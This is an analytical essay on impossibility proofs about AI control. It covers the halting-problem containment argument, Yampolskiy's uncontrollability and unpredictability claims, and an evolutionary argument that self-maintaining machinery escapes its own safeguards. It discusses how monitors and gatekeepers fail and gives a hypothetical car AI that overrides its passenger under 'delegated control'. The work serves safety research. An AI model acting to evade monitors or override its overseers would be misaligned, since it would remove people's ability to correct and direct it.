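# Why impossibility results about controlling AI have no common mathematical framework, and what one would need

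## What does it mean to say that an AI cannot be controlled?

The AI control problem is the problem of keeping an AI system's behaviour within limits that people have chosen, even when the system is more capable than the people who run it. Engineers train systems towards acceptable goals, test them before release, monitor them in use, confine them to closed environments and keep a means of switching them off. Some writers argue that one or more of these methods must fail against a sufficiently advanced system. They argue this in essays or through impossibility results, which are proofs that, under stated assumptions, no method of a given kind can do a given thing. These results use different definitions of control and different models of the machine, so two papers with almost the same title may prove unrelated things.

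The controller is the person, program or institution that tries to govern an AI system, and that AI system is the controlled system. The requirement is the condition that the controlled system has to meet, such as never performing a forbidden action.

### Two senses of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that." He added that he had always used the word in the second sense.

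Further work affects a proven impossibility differently from a failure to find a solution. People understand gears well enough to prove that no collection of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine, and another decade of tinkering will not change that. When people do not understand a field, their failure to find a solution may only reflect how little they know. Yudkowsky once dismissed a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible in this second sense, but later added it to his list of things to do.

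Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quoted the distinction and said he was aiming at the first sense. He also quoted Yudkowsky's older remark that to say something cannot be done is to generalise over every approach anyone will ever think up, and that a single counterexample refutes it. Nobody can check every approach one by one, so a proof defines a class of approaches and shows that nothing in the class works. Its conclusion therefore applies only to that class.

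### The seven parts of a control claim

"Control" is as loose a word as "impossible". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even long discussions of losing control of AI often do not establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that could plausibly be reached but would not come about by themselves, and then to reach them reliably. They deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context. For a computer engineer, "reliably" may mean that a machine runs within its specified conditions 95 percent of the time; for a traveller, it may mean arriving unless something extraordinary happens. They also treat control as relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it.

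That openness suits their purpose, since they want a definition that covers schoolteachers and governments as well as power stations. A proof cannot work with it. Nobody can prove that reliable control is impossible until somebody has said how reliable, and several other things besides. A claim about control becomes definitely true or false once its author has filled in seven parts:

1. Systems. Does the claim cover one particular model, every program that fits on a certain computer, or every program there could be?
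2. The controller's powers. It may only be able to approve or refuse, or it may also interrupt the system, rewrite it or choose how to train it.
3. Information. The controller may see the source code, the outputs, a noisy measurement or nothing at all.
4. Requirement. What must the controlled system do, or never do?
5. Standard of success. Must the controller succeed always, usually, or to within a stated error?
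6. Resources. How much time, memory and testing does the controller get?
7. Order of quantifiers. Must one controller work for every system, or may each system have its own?

A complete control claim has all seven of these parts. Most published claims include only some of them, so readers have to guess the rest, and they guess differently.

### A system with two starting states

A small example shows how much depends on the unstated parts. A system starts in one of two states, A or B, and the controller cannot see which. The controller makes one choice, L or R.

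| Starting state | Controller picks L | Controller picks R |
|---|---|---|
| A | safe | unsafe |
| B | unsafe | safe |

Every starting state has a safe action, but no single action is safe for every starting state. In symbols, with *s* for the state and *a* for the action, ∀*s* ∃*a* Safe(*s*, *a*) is true and ∃*a* ∀*s* Safe(*s*, *a*) is false. The formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers, and an English sentence like "there is always a safe action" can mean either.

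How often a controller can succeed depends on what it knows about the state. A controller that sees the state can follow the rule "L in A, R in B" and succeed every time. One that follows a sensor with 90 percent accuracy in each state succeeds 90 percent of the time. One that flips a coin succeeds half the time, and no controller without a sensor can guarantee more than that. This is an impossibility result, and its complete proof is that a controller that picks L with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p* in state A and 1 − *p* in state B, and these probabilities cannot both exceed one half.

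The other parts matter just as much. With more resources, such as three sensor readings with independent errors, the controller can follow the majority and raise its success rate from 90 to 97.2 percent. Five readings raise it to about 99.1 percent, but no finite number raises it to 100. If the controller has a new power, resetting the system to A before acting, it needs no sensor, because L is then always right. If the population of systems changes so that nine in ten start in A, a controller that always picks L without a sensor also succeeds 90 percent of the time, although it fails on every system that starts in B. A success rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is an average over systems or a guarantee for each one.

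So whether "the system can be controlled" is true depends on what the controller sees and how often it must succeed. The statement is true if the controller sees the state. If the controller does not see the state, the statement is false when control must always succeed, but true when succeeding half the time is enough.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby based his account of regulation on a game of the same kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player picks a row of a table, a second player who knows the row picks a column, and the entry there is the outcome. With a suitable table the second player can force any outcome, and Ashby wrote that this player has "complete control". If the table never repeats an outcome within a column and the second player always makes the same move, the first player controls the outcome instead. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler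 who does not know which of three guests is coming. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits Mr. A and Mr. C, and gin suits Mrs. B, but no drink suits all three, so the butler can be sure of serving the right drink only if he sees who has come before he pours.

Ashby also wrote that such an impossibility comes from the arrangement of the table, not from the properties of matter, so no new device or circuit can overthrow it. The table itself has to come from experiment. A proof about AI may therefore be logically perfect and still not apply to a real system, because the system's table may differ from the one used in the proof.

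### How many kinds of "always" there are

The words "always" and "usually" are too imprecise to set the standard of success. Game theorists, who study a player acting against an opponent, distinguish several meanings. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) calls a strategy surely winning if every possible course of play meets the objective, whatever the opponent does. The strategy is almost-surely winning if the objective is met with probability 1, and positively winning if that probability is above zero. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will succeed almost surely but not surely, because an endless run of tails is possible even though its probability is zero.

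*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) uses a further standard, limit-sure winning, in which the player can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as anyone asks. Written out, the difference lies again in the quantifiers:

- Almost sure: there is a strategy that wins with probability 1 against every opponent.
- Limit sure: for every error ε above zero, there is a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent.

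In the second case the player may use a different strategy for each ε, and there may be no best strategy. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) illustrates this with the snowball game. A player hides behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by an opponent who has one snowball. If the player hides forever, the opponent can wait forever, and the player never gets home. If the player ever runs with probability above zero, the opponent can throw at that moment and has some chance of hitting him. So no strategy gets the player home with probability 1. But he can get home with probability at least 1 − ε by running with probability ε in each round and otherwise hiding. An opponent who keeps waiting will eventually let him through, and one who throws will hit him with probability only ε and otherwise waste the snowball.

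One author could publish a correct proof that the player cannot guarantee his safety, and another could publish a correct proof that he can get as close to certain safety as he likes. Both results also hold for the controller of the two-state system if there is no limit on how many sensor readings it can take.

### Basic concepts of computability

In these games the obstacle is missing information or an opponent's move. Many proofs about AI rely on a different obstacle, which comes from the theory of computation and remains even when the controller can read everything.

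The standard model of a computer in that theory is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, and a finite table of rules determines what it prints there, which way it moves and what state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes two idealisations: the tape is infinite, and a function counts as computable however long the machine takes. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for every computable problem there is a Turing machine that computes it. Together these imply that if a Turing machine can't compute a function even with unlimited time and memory, no real computer can either. Proving that a function is computable is a weaker result, because some computable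 functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

The relevant questions have the form "decide, for any given *x*, whether *x* has a certain property", where *x* is usually a program. A set of programs is decidable if some program always stops and correctly answers whether a given *x* belongs to the set. A set is confirmable (textbooks use "computably enumerable" or "recognizable") if some procedure eventually returns yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares a confirmable set to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. If both a set and its complement are confirmable, the set is decidable, because we can alternate between steps of the two procedures until one of them returns yes, as one eventually must.

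The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. No program can do this. Suppose a program D could. If we number all programs, we can write a program G that takes a number *n* and runs D to check whether program *n* stops on input *n*. G then loops forever if D outputs yes, and stops if D outputs no. Since G is a program, it has a number too. When G runs with its own number as input, it stops exactly when D outputs that it does not. D is therefore wrong about G, which contradicts the supposition.

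Halting is still confirmable, because anyone can run the program and wait for it to stop. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, halting would be decidable, which it is not.

Written as seven-part statements, this result and the one about the blind controller look like this:

| Part | Blind controller of the two-state system | Program that predicts halting |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | one that starts in A and one that starts in B | every program with every input |
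| Powers | pick L or R | answer "stops" or "never stops" |
| Information | none | the complete code and input |
| Requirement | the action is safe | the answer is correct |
| Standard of success | better than half the time on each system | always |
| Resources | one action, with any random device | any finite amount of time and memory |
| Order of quantifiers | one controller for both systems | one program for all cases |

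In both columns, each case is trivial on its own. For any one program and input, either a program that only prints "stops" or one that only prints "never stops" is correct, just as either L or R is safe. The difficulty is that one method must handle every case. The blind controller fails because it lacks information that a sensor would supply, whereas the halting predictor fails even though it already has all the information there is. Pérez-Acle describes an obstruction of this second kind as "computational, not informational", and more transparency does not remove it.

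Mathematicians usually prove a new undecidability result by reduction, a translation showing that a solution to one problem would solve another. If every instance of the halting problem can be translated mechanically into an instance of a new problem with the same answer, then a program that decided the new problem would also decide halting. No program can decide halting, so none can decide the new problem. Translating the new problem into the halting problem would not show that the new problem is undecidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emil Post used this method in 1947 on a question from algebra, by showing that a program able to decide it could also decide whether a Turing machine ever prints a given symbol, which Turing had already proved undecidable.

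Pérez-Acle translates Goldbach's conjecture into a question about whether a program is safe. The conjecture, which was open when he wrote, is that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. His program checks these numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. The program is short and readable, and it passes every test of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would mean settling the conjecture. This is only one hard instance, and proving a problem undecidable requires a translation that covers every instance of the halting problem. The best-known argument that AI containment is undecidable supplies one.

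Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand characters or contains a certain instruction, which are easy to decide. It also leaves open whether a program could confirm every "yes" answer to an undecidable question, or every "no" answer, which can be more useful for a controller to know.

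### What makes a claim checkable

People can check a claim that control is impossible if its assumptions are explicit and they can find any step that fails. "I can't see any way to do that" can't be checked this way, even when it comes from a sincere expert, because it contains no steps to examine, so others can answer it only by finding a way.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, observe that impossibility theorems rest on a contradiction, as the halting proof does. Physicists call theirs no-go theorems, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes one as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be rejected. The theorem does not determine which one, and readers can choose only if the author has listed every assumption.

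*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) draws a practical lesson from Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A body such as the Forest Service cannot have a democratic procedure that meets them all, but the list shows that it could change a condition, a background assumption, or the goal itself.

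Pérez-Acle's paper states its assumptions, including that programs can express any computation and run without a time limit, and that every rule for approving a program comes with evidence that a machine can check. An engineer who runs an agent's code under a strict time limit can therefore identify which assumption the system violates without disputing the proof. The paper also lists claims it does not make, including any about the probability that deployed AI agents will cause harm.

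A critic may also find that the proof does not establish what its author claimed. Several theorems had supposedly shown that quantum mechanics could not be completed by adding hidden variables, which are underlying facts that the theory leaves out. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell began the paper containing his own famous theorem by explaining why the earlier theorems fell far short of showing this.

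## What do the informal arguments mean by "control"?

Yampolskiy wanted to prove that people cannot fully control advanced AI, so he needed a definition of control. He followed Legg and colleagues, who had collected many definitions of intelligence and derived a formal one from them. He collected 38 definitions of the AI control problem and closely related ideas, such as alignment and friendly AI.

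These definitions differ on what counts as success. Some concern the machine's motives, for instance that it "won't want to do bad things". Others concern authority, and require even the most intelligent systems to stay strictly under human control. Others concern only results. A machine that ignored every order could have good motives and produce good results, but nobody would have authority over it.

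They also differ in how many systems they cover. One "global" version requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control, and Yampolskiy quotes two short proofs that this requirement cannot be met. In one, somebody takes an AI with proven safeguards, removes them and distributes the result too widely for anyone to recall it. In the other, somebody independently builds an equally capable AI and never adds safeguards. Both proofs work if nobody can stop such a person, but they don't show that the original AI, or any other single AI, is out of control.

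Yampolskiy also quotes a mathematical definition by Worley. An AI *A* is aligned with a human *H* over a set of choices if, for every pair of choices *x* and *y*, U_H(*x*) ≤ U_H(*y*) implies U_A(*x*) ≤ U_A(*y*), where U_H and U_A measure how much the human and the AI value each choice. Because this is a formula, anyone can test it, and it has at least two faults. An AI that values all choices equally passes, whatever the human wants. And if the human is indifferent between two choices, the condition applies in both directions, so the AI must be indifferent too, although Worley wanted to leave the AI free to have preferences about things that don't matter to people.

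Nobody can test Yampolskiy's own definition in this way, because it is a question and so is neither true nor false. Under the heading "Formal Definition", he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". The question gives a rough idea of the controller and the controlled system, but does not specify what the controller can do, what it can see or how long it has. He sets the standard of success separately, at 100 percent, because he thinks partial safety is worthless where human survival is at stake. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), kept the question and the proofs almost unchanged.

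He also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control the hardest system would also control easier ones. But a proof that nothing can control the hardest system would not show whether easier ones can be controlled, and Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and safe.

### An order to disobey

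His proofs rely on a more concrete account that distinguishes four kinds of control. He illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | an order to disobey defeats it |
| Implicit | stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | none of its own |
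| Aligned | guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop | none of its own |
| Delegated | waits for no order and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | the AI is in charge, with values that differ from ours |

He claims that none of the four can give people both safety and control with complete certainty. The proof against explicit control adapts the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false":

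1. Suppose an AI carries out every order literally.
2. Somebody orders it to "Disobey!"
3. If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, so it violates the order.
4. If it disobeys, it violates the order as well.
5. Either way it has violated an order, so it is not under explicit control.

The argument from the order "Disobey!" is valid if explicit control means fulfilling every order that anyone can phrase. But a much simpler order also shows that such control is impossible. A machine told to draw a four-sided triangle will fail, because nobody can draw one. Yampolskiy distinguishes the two orders because only "Disobey!" is broken by being obeyed. That difference does not matter if control requires fulfilling every order, since the machine can fulfil neither.

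The proof fails if the controller can give only orders that are possible to fulfil. The tic-tac-toe program, for example, accepts only moves, and no move contradicts itself. The proof also has no bearing on safety, since a machine that receives the order "Disobey!" may do nothing. The example of the car that stops on the highway does show the danger of literal obedience, but it is a separate and better argument.

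Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. He calls present humanity H₀ and the improved humanity H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. He argues that the AI would serve the improved humanity, whose values present people would not accept, and who might even decide that humanity should stop having children. People lose control here by definition, because under delegated control the AI decides. The claim that they also lose safety depends on a guess about what wiser people would want, and the notation is not evidence for that guess. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, or it would not be very useful. But a doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants is still useful, because the doctor knows more about how to get it.

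The remaining two kinds, implicit and aligned control, are the ones most engineers would want. They need their own impossibility proof, which Yampolskiy does not give. He calls them "just intermediates" between the extremes, each trading some safety for some control, but an intermediate can succeed where both extremes fail. For example, a car under implicit control could respond to "Disobey!" by asking the passenger what he means. Yampolskiy also allows that a compromise system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

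### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof is again a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
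4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends on what "smarter" means. If a system counts as smarter only when it makes some decisions that no person could foresee, the definition already contains the conclusion. On other readings, step 3 fails. A system that reaches an expert's decisions a million times faster is smarter in an ordinary sense, but the expert could still predict those decisions given enough time. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program and its inputs could work out each decision by hand without being clever. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

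Even if we accept the proof, it shows only that a person cannot predict every decision. They could still predict 99 out of 100, and Yampolskiy notes that statistical prediction may still do better than chance. He also says that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves but knew it would try to win. He quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's view that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design.

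Unpredictability prevents control only for some requirements. Nobody can predict which move a superhuman chess program will make, but the move is certain to be legal if the board software rejects illegal ones. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That conclusion also needs the premise that safety requires foreseeing each action, which is false for the requirement that moves be legal.

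### A survey of 44 results

Brcic and Yampolskiy wanted their survey to reach many readers, so they avoided strict formalisation and wrote in what they call "lawyerese". They define a system as any non-empty part of the universe, and say that system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach a set of states that A desires. A proof could use this definition more easily than Yampolskiy's question, because it makes the requirement a set of states. But "can" is still vague, since it might mean that A succeeds from every starting state or only from some, and every time or only usually. They add that such control would not make people safe, since people often make unsafe choices.

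They sort impossibility results by five mechanisms:

- Deduction: a set of formal rules cannot settle every question that someone can pose in it. Rice's theorem is an example.
- Indistinguishability: different facts produce the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them.
- Induction: a finite amount of experience fits many different models of the world. The "no free lunch" theorems, for instance, show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.
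- Tradeoffs: several goals cannot all reach their best values together, as in Arrow's theorem on voting.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it takes more time or memory than anyone has.

The blind controller of the two-state system fails through indistinguishability, and the program that predicts halting fails through deduction. Knowing the mechanism of a failure helps in finding a remedy, but it doesn't help much in comparing two results, because they can share a mechanism and still concern different controllers and requirements.

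The survey's main table lists 44 results and grades how well each has been proved. Eight are graded "not proven", though one of these, on whether people can comprehend an AI's explanations, has a proof in another paper that defines comprehension differently. Five have proofs that Brcic and Yampolskiy consider not rigorous, and two hold only under stated conditions. These 15 qualified grades make up about a third of the table and are most common among results about AI itself. Six of the eleven results that the survey describes from AI safety research have a qualified grade, as do the survey's three new theorems. Many of the entries with an unqualified "yes" are older theorems by mathematicians and economists, such as Gödel, Turing and Arrow.

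One of the new theorems shows how easily a proof in ordinary language can go wrong. It states that if somebody accidentally copies a self-interested agent, neither copy can perfectly control the other. The proof sketch rules out explicit and implicit control because both copies are selfish. For aligned control, it establishes only that success "is not guaranteed", since both copies want the same scarce resource. According to the sketch, one copy could still control the other in some circumstances. This doesn't show that control is impossible, which is what the theorem claims unless "perfectly" means "in all circumstances".

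In a survey that covers Yampolskiy's own proof, Brcic and Yampolskiy grade the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigour "under degenerate conditions", by which they mean the self-contradictory order. They point out that the proof covers only explicit control and applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to an agent trying to control itself. No soldier could obey the order "Disobey!", for example, yet officers direct soldiers every day. The survey therefore calls for more research on the other three kinds of control.

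Brcic and Yampolskiy are similarly careful about a theorem that Yampolskiy uses as supporting evidence. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and a regulator may be good enough without being optimal. They also tie control to observing a system's state, a link that control theory defines more exactly. Yampolskiy argues more generally that solving AI control would overturn many established impossibility results. Showing this would require a reduction for each result, proving that a controller of AI could be used to solve the unsolvable problem.

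### Can a machine control its own side effects?

In Yampolskiy's arguments, people try to govern a machine. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, ask whether a machine could govern its own effects on the world well enough for people to survive. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, set out three steps for a proof that it could not:

1. Define "control", "general AI" and "stays safe" so that they match what people can observe.
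2. Specify the rules that such a physical system must follow, either by definition or from tested laws.
3. Reason step by step to find out whether controlling the AI contradicts its staying safe.

Ellen takes the definition of control from the survey and adds that in practice control is a loop. The machine detects what is happening around it, models its surroundings, simulates the effects of its actions, and corrects those effects after comparing them with reference values. General AI, which Ellen elsewhere calls fully autonomous AI, is self-sufficient learning machinery that keeps changing itself in response to its surroundings and makes and maintains its own parts without human help. A fully automated economy would qualify, but a chatbot that depends on human engineers would not.

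Ellen defines safety as conditions on Earth staying within the range that human bodies can survive. By that definition, a machine that ran everything could be safe as long as people lived. Yampolskiy, by contrast, would count a car that drives its owner to the gym unasked as a loss of control.

Ellen separates two claims that the machine would not stay safe. "Uncontainability" means nobody can give a sound guarantee that the long-run chance of human extinction stays below some acceptable percentage. "Convergence" means that this chance approaches certainty. Convergence is a much stronger claim, because a risk may be small even if nobody can prove it is. Others use the first term differently. Yampolskiy told Ellen that he had used "uncontainable" for an AI that people cannot confine to a box, while the survey uses "uncontainability" for the halting-problem argument of Alfonseca and colleagues,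 about recognising harmful intentions in advance.

The argument for what Landry and Ellen call substrate-needs convergence starts from the fact that physical parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery has to make replacements. Its parts also affect their surroundings in many small ways. Parts whose effects happen to help their own type persist and multiply become more common, whether or not anyone planned it. Machines and people need different conditions. Chipmaking requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, while human bodies need something close to room temperature. The machinery's control loop can detect and correct only a fraction of its effects. The rest accumulate, making conditions better for machines and worse for people, until people can no longer survive. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

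*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) summarised the argument without taking a side. Several readers agreed that the crux was its fifth premise, that a superintelligence would need strictly more control against evolutionary pressure than is available to any system. Petillo had written that proving this was beyond the scope of the post, and one reader asked for a link to the proof. A defender of the argument replied that readers would not recognise a proof, and would first have to spend time understanding the argument's overall shape.

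That reply has some merit when a proof is difficult, but it leaves the premise unproved. The premise is an inequality, and nobody can check it until both sides have a unit. Neither Ellen's post nor the replies to Petillo define a unit for "the amount of control".

A commenter on Ellen's post, Mitchell, also objected that machines could leave Earth or live in symbiosis with people. Mitchell argued that intelligent beings can forgo material benefits, since parents teach children habits that do not come naturally and India's Hindu majority has refrained from eating cows for many generations. A superintelligence might do so even more reliably, with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once.

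Ellen replied that a population of machine parts does not decide anything together. If some left Earth, others would stay and multiply, so almost all of them would have to show restraint. People and cows also need nearly the same environment, and a few thousand years of religion is a short time in evolution. Redundant safeguards work well in aircraft software because the code stays the same, whereas this machinery would keep changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed to handle. Mitchell was not persuaded that failure was inevitable in every possible world, and another reader thought Ellen had asserted the power of evolution more than proved it.

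In the discussion of Petillo's summary, a critic argued that small errors need not build up, because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A defender pointed to Boeing, where a door came off an aircraft in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to greater vigilance. This shows that careful organisations sometimes fail, which the critic had not denied. The defenders' better reply was that evolution would favour errors that help machines spread, so the errors would not cancel out.

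The disagreement also depends on what "long term" means. Ellen defines it as infinite time in theory and as decades to centuries in practice. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in every century, the total risk over five centuries is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent, but over infinite time it approaches certainty. If better safeguards instead halve the risk each century, the total can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 percent, even over infinite time. So control can always be imperfect without making extinction inevitable. Landry and Ellen need their fifth premise to show that the risk cannot keep falling fast enough to keep extinction from becoming certain. Petillo, replying to a similar objection, said that the argument does not assume infinite time.

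In *Designing for Perpetual Control*, Ellen compares safe, self-changing AI to a perpetual motion machine, saying that the AI would lose its intended behaviour as the machine loses its energy. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because they have tested the conservation of energy, but nobody has established a similar law for intended behaviour. Ellen accepts that other researchers have to verify the argument's logic and premises. Supporters of this research met in Louisville in June 2025 for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, whose aims included formalising the topic. The reading list on HΩ's workshop page still marked a paper on a logical framework as forthcoming.

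### What informal arguments can include

One clear advantage of informal arguments is that they can cover things a narrow model leaves out. A proof about a fixed program that gives one answer does not account for hardware that wears out, factories that make the replacements, or competition between copies. If these cause the danger, even a flawless theorem about the program will not cover it. As one reply to Petillo's critics points out, engineering disasters tend to come from factors the engineers did not know they had to model. Even Mitchell valued the ecological perspective, but thought that presenting it as a proof of impossibility weakened it.

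Ellen also describes a mechanism that a formal model could easily overlook. If a safeguard removes every harmful variant it can detect, the ones it cannot detect remain and can keep spreading. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way.

This part of the argument is easy to formalise. Suppose a harmful variant grows by a fraction *s* in each generation and the safeguards then remove a fraction *c* of it. It spreads if (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1. If *s* is 10 percent, the safeguards have to remove at least about 9.1 percent of the variant to stop it from spreading. If they cannot detect it, *c* is zero and any positive *s* lets it spread. In this model, "control needed" and "control available" are both fractions removed per generation, so we can compare them. Landry and Ellen could fairly object that real machinery would keep producing new variants with unknown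 values of *s* and *c*. To prove their fifth premise, they would have to show that for some harmful variant the fraction removed must stay too low to stop it, whatever safeguards the machine builds.

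## Does the halting problem show that AI cannot be controlled?

The informal arguments lack a definition of control that a proof can use. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), gives one and uses the halting problem to prove that no program can meet it. They published a revised version in a journal under the same title in 2021.

In both versions an AI is a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). To contain the AI, a controller has to stop it from acting whenever R(D) would harm humans, and allow it to act otherwise. Two functions do this:

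- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D), then disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

### The proof step by step

The proof uses a third program, HaltHarm. HaltHarm takes any Turing machine T and any input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

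1. Suppose some program computes Harm correctly for every R and D.
2. Pick any T and I, and use that program to compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)).
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to call HarmHumans, so the answer is TRUE.
4. If T never stops on I, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction, so the answer is FALSE.
5. The program therefore decides the halting problem, which no program can do.

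This is a valid reduction from the halting problem. It works without a definition of harm, because any forbidden operation could replace HarmHumans. But step 4 assumes that running T harms nobody, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. If the requirement also forbade using too much electricity, a long run of T could violate it before HarmHumans was called, and step 4 would fail.

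They also claim that any solution must simulate R in isolation to see what it would do. The proof does not use this claim, and the claim is not always true. For example, if a simple program's code contains no call to HarmHumans, a reader can tell without running the program that it will not call HarmHumans.

The theorem is about Harm. Strictly, the corollary that containment is incomputable takes one more step, because a controller might work without calling Harm. The missing step is that a correct controller disables a run exactly when the run is harmful, so its decision gives the value of Harm. This argument works only because the controller has to decide before the run starts.

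### What the definition of Control demands

Written as a seven-part statement, the corollary looks like this:

| Part | What the corollary assumes | Would changing it make control possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | every program with every input | yes, for a program that somebody can prove safe |
| Powers | allow or disable a run before it starts | yes, if the controller can interrupt the run just before the harm |
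| Information | the complete code and input | no, the controller already has all of it |
| Requirement | disable every harmful run and allow every harmless one | yes, if the controller may also disable harmless runs |
| Standard of success | always right | not if it must still be right two-thirds of the time on every program |
| Resources | any finite amount of time and memory | no, the controller already has no fixed limit |
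| Order of quantifiers | one controller for all cases | yes, because in any single case either "allow" or "disable" is right |

The controller must disable every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A one-line program that disables every run is completely safe, and fails this requirement only because it also disables harmless runs. The theorem therefore shows that no program can separate harmful runs from harmless ones exactly, but it doesn't show that safety is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues knew about the extreme of disabling everything, and observed that sealing an AI inside a Faraday cage would mean giving up its benefits.

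A gatekeeper can admit some harmless programs without being able to identify all of them. Pérez-Acle writes P for the set of all harmless programs and O for those that a gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set A of programs it admits satisfies O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If O equals P, then A must also equal P, which the halting problem rules out. If O contains only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them by a simple inspection of the code. Engineers already use gatekeepers that don't sort programs exactly. The eBPF verifier admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Proof-carrying code requires every program to come with a safety proof that a machine can check.

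Such a gatekeeper always rejects some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper admits it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the gatekeeper admitted the program, the search would succeed and the program would act, so a gatekeeper that never admits harmful programs must reject it. The search then never succeeds, and the rejected program is harmless. Losing this program does not matter, but crude rules exclude useful programs too. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "no forbidden operation anywhere in the code" on every model of a certain small kind. The rule admitted 71.9 percent of the harmless models with three states and only 47.3 percent of those with five.

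The controller's powers matter as much as the requirement. A controller that can interrupt a run can let HaltHarm start and stop it just before it calls HarmHumans. If T never stops, the controller never interferes. It prevents all harm and leaves every harmless run alone, without needing to know in advance whether T stops. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) treats judging a program in advance, monitoring it and rewriting it as separate methods of enforcement. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only judging in advance. Monitoring works here because HarmHumans is a single, recognisable operation, but real harm may consist of many steps that each look innocent.

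Lowering the standard of success does not always avoid the impossibility. Pérez-Acle shows that a controller that flips coins, and is right with probability at least two-thirds on every program, could be turned into one that is always right. The method is to work through the possible coin flips until one answer has more than half of the total probability. This result does not rule out a controller that is right about most programs and badly wrong about a few.

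### What changed in the journal version

The 2021 journal version has the same three programs, proof and main assumption as the 2016 preprint, but its wording is more careful. The conclusion is now that "total containment" is impossible, rather than containment in general. The journal version also includes a new definition of the halting problem, which states that people can predict whether some programs halt, though not all.

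According to a new paragraph after the corollary, approximate solutions may help, leaving at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem implies that a controller that always reaches a verdict is wrong about some cases, but not that its error rate is positive. The error rate depends on how often each case comes up, which the paper does not specify. The errors could also all be refusals of harmless runs, in which case the controller would never permit harm.

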